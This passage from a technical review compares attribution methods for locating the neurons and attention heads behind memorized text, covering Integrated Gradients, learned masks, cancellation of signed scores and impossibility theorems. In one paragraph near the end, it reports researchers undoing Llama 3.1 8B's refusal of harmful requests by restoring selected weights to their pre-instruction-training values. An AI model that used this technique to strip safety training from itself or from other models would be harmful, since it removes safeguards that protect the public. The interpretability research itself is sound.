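IG scored far below all the learned masks on CPR but close to the best on Compactness, where it beat both older masks by a wide margin. Those older masks are trained for a single set size, so the order they give within the set may mean little. On attention heads and whole blocks, combining masks trained for many sizes improved both measures, but it took about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka attribution and still gave worse results.

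Memorization studies ablate small sets of neurons, so Compactness is the more relevant measure, but it tests keeping the top neurons rather than ablating them. If two neurons are redundant, a mask trained to keep as few neurons as possible can drop one of them. Ablating the one it kept would then leave the other working, whereas IG scores both equally. This could favour IG for removing text, yet Hard Concrete removed more of the passages memorized in pretraining. The version of IG in the table also moves the whole prompt along the path, so all the layers change together, while the memorization studies scale one layer at a time.

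Learning a mask does not make the ranking specific to the memorized text either. In the three-neuron example, any mask trained only to preserve $F$ has to keep the shared neuron.

### Opposite signs and equal quotas

Chang and colleagues score a neuron for a passage by averaging its signed scores over all the tokens. Suppose a neuron adds 0.30 to the probability of 12 tokens in a 48-token suffix and lowers the probability of the other 36 by 0.10. These contributions cancel, so the neuron's score is zero and it probably won't be ablated. But the model may depend on it for those 12 tokens, and one wrong token can derail a recitation.

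Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation. Stoehr and colleagues used the largest absolute gradient in each component. But an absolute score does not distinguish neurons that support the memorized tokens from neurons that oppose them, and ablating an opposing neuron could make the recitation more reliable. Averaging only the positive scores would avoid both problems, and would give the neuron in the example a score of 0.075. Nobody appears to have measured how often such cancellation occurs in memorized text.

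The choice of score can change what researchers conclude from ablation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English, first ranking them by the average absolute value of gradient times activation. Ablating the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the English neurons had a significant selective effect in only five. When the researchers ranked neurons in nine models by the difference in activation between the languages, the selective effect was significant in seven models for each language. The apparent difference between Chinese and English therefore depended largely on the ranking method.

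Selecting the same share of neurons in every layer may also harm the model's performance on other text, because it ablates neurons even in layers that matter little to the passage. Cao and colleagues instead applied one threshold to all layers, as in the original BERT study. That requires scores to be comparable across layers, and IG did worse on injected sentences when used to rank neurons across the whole model.

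A compromise would give each layer a quota in proportion to the sum of its positive scores. But layers that duplicate each other's information could all receive quotas that are too small.

### Attention outside the search

Most of the memorization studies score only feed-forward neurons, so their rankings cannot include an attention head, however important it is. Stoehr and colleagues examined both neurons and heads. They compared 442 paragraphs for which GPT-Neo 125M reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly from the first 50 with 12,422 paragraphs that it could not continue for more than 10 tokens. The gradients for memorized paragraphs were spread over many components but were more concentrated in the lower layers, where head 2 in layer 1 stood out.

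This head mostly attends to rare, distinctive words. The researchers also replaced the tokens of a prefix one at a time with a random token. In one paragraph, changing the word "email" made the model depart from the original text 45 tokens earlier, although the word came about 20 tokens before the suffix. An attention head has to carry information from such a word to the position where the model predicts the next token. A feed-forward neuron may then respond to that information and receive a high IG score, while the head that carried it receives no score.

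The evidence for this head is limited. It comes from one small model, and a different method, which swaps activations between runs, pointed to other components. The head could also be part of a general mechanism for using rare words.

Diffusion models, which generate images by turning noise into a picture step by step, provide a more recent parallel. They use *cross-attention* to connect the picture to the prompt. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, measured how much each head's attention pattern changed when the model received the prompt. For memorized pictures, a few heads in the first four cross-attention layers changed far more than the rest. Suppressing the three most affected heads in a layer made the output much less similar to the training image. Suppressing three random heads had a moderate effect, and suppressing the three least affected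 had almost none.

Lian and colleagues then removed only the part of these heads' output that came from the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, doing this in the first four layers reduced similarity to the training image from 0.51 to 0.16, while the score for matching the prompt fell from 0.30 to 0.26. Doing it in the other twelve layers reduced similarity less, to 0.22, and lowered the prompt score more, to 0.19. They did not compare attention heads with feed-forward neurons, and cross-attention to a prompt differs from attention within a text. Their results show that attention can be a good target for suppressing memorized output, but they do not show that feed-forward blocks are a poor target.

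IG can score any internal activation, but researchers choose to restrict the search to feed-forward neurons. When Arora and colleagues used it to rank feed-forward neurons and attention heads together, its average Compactness stayed at 0.60.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raises a more general objection to the axioms themselves. It proves that methods satisfying both *completeness* and *linearity* can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to certain changes. Linearity, as the paper defines it, means that when a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the same score as it would if its own function were the whole model. IG has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

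The theorems concern a user who sees only the scores and must choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the actual input, such as whether the output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly. A user who ignores the scores and answers "rises" with probability $q$ is right with probability $q$ when the output rises and $1 - q$ when it falls, so the two success rates sum to 1. For a sufficiently varied class of models, no rule based on complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher total.

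A single neuron is enough to show why. Compare

$$f(h) = h \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(h) = 3h - 2h^2$$

Both functions are 0 at $h = 0$ and 1 at $h = 1$, so by *completeness* the score is 1 in both cases. But increasing $h$ slightly from 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$, a difference that the plain gradients, 1 and −1, correctly show. A complete score reflects the total change between the baseline and the input, so it can hide how the function behaves near the input.

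The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of models can represent enough piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can. The features do not have to be pixels or words. If a transformer is cut at a hidden layer and its neurons are treated as features, the theorem should apply to questions such as whether raising a neuron's activation by 10% would make the memorized token more likely.

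The theorem does not apply to complete ablation, which sets the neuron to zero. Zero is also the usual baseline, so the baseline lies inside the range of interest and the theorem's assumption fails. For a whole layer, *completeness* gives the exact effect of ablation, but the scores are still ambiguous for individual neurons, as the earlier two-neuron examples show.

The theorem is also a worst-case result about a class of models, so it does not imply that IG's rankings are useless in a typical trained network. However, Bilodeau and colleagues report failures on average over random polynomials and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend defining the task precisely and running the model many times to measure the behaviour of interest. Memorization researchers already do this when they ablate the top-ranked neurons and measure the loss. The theorem is a good reason not to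 treat a high score as proof that a neuron matters, but a weaker reason not to use IG to suggest which neurons to test.

Arora and colleagues point out that the theorem does not cover their method. Adding the same constant to every Matryoshka score leaves all the masks unchanged, so the scores need not add up to any particular total. They consider it more important that their method directly optimizes the result the researcher cares about, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended.

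### The case for IG

IG needs no training, although it was slower than the pruning methods in Chang and colleagues' tests. The researcher chooses an output, a baseline and a number of steps, whereas a learned mask can fail because of a poor training setting. For example, Matryoshka attribution fell behind IG in Compactness on feed-forward neurons when Arora and colleagues left a small constant in the Adam optimizer at its default of $10^{-8}$. It caught up only when they raised the constant to $10^{-2}$.

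Another test measured how well the methods recovered neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that earlier experiments had identified as important for arithmetic. IG ranked many of these neurons highly, and Matryoshka attribution did as well or better with suitable settings. The older learned masks did no better than chance. But on injected sentences, the learned masks found far more of the correct neurons than IG did, so neither approach is better at localization in general.

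Because of the axioms, each IG score is also a share of the effect of switching off a layer. A score from a learned mask has no such interpretation and can only be compared with other scores from the same training run.

IG also did comparatively little harm to other text when researchers removed memorized passages, partly because it erased those passages less thoroughly. This advantage may not extend to other uses. Arora and colleagues tried to stop Llama 3.1 8B from refusing harmful requests by restoring 1% of its weights to their values before instruction training. When they chose the weights with expected gradients, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 75% to 48%. With Matryoshka attribution, it fell only to 72%, and the model refused less often.

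IG is so close to the first step of Matryoshka training that a researcher could combine the two, starting with IG scores and then training the masks on both memorized and ordinary text. This would address both joint removal and specificity.
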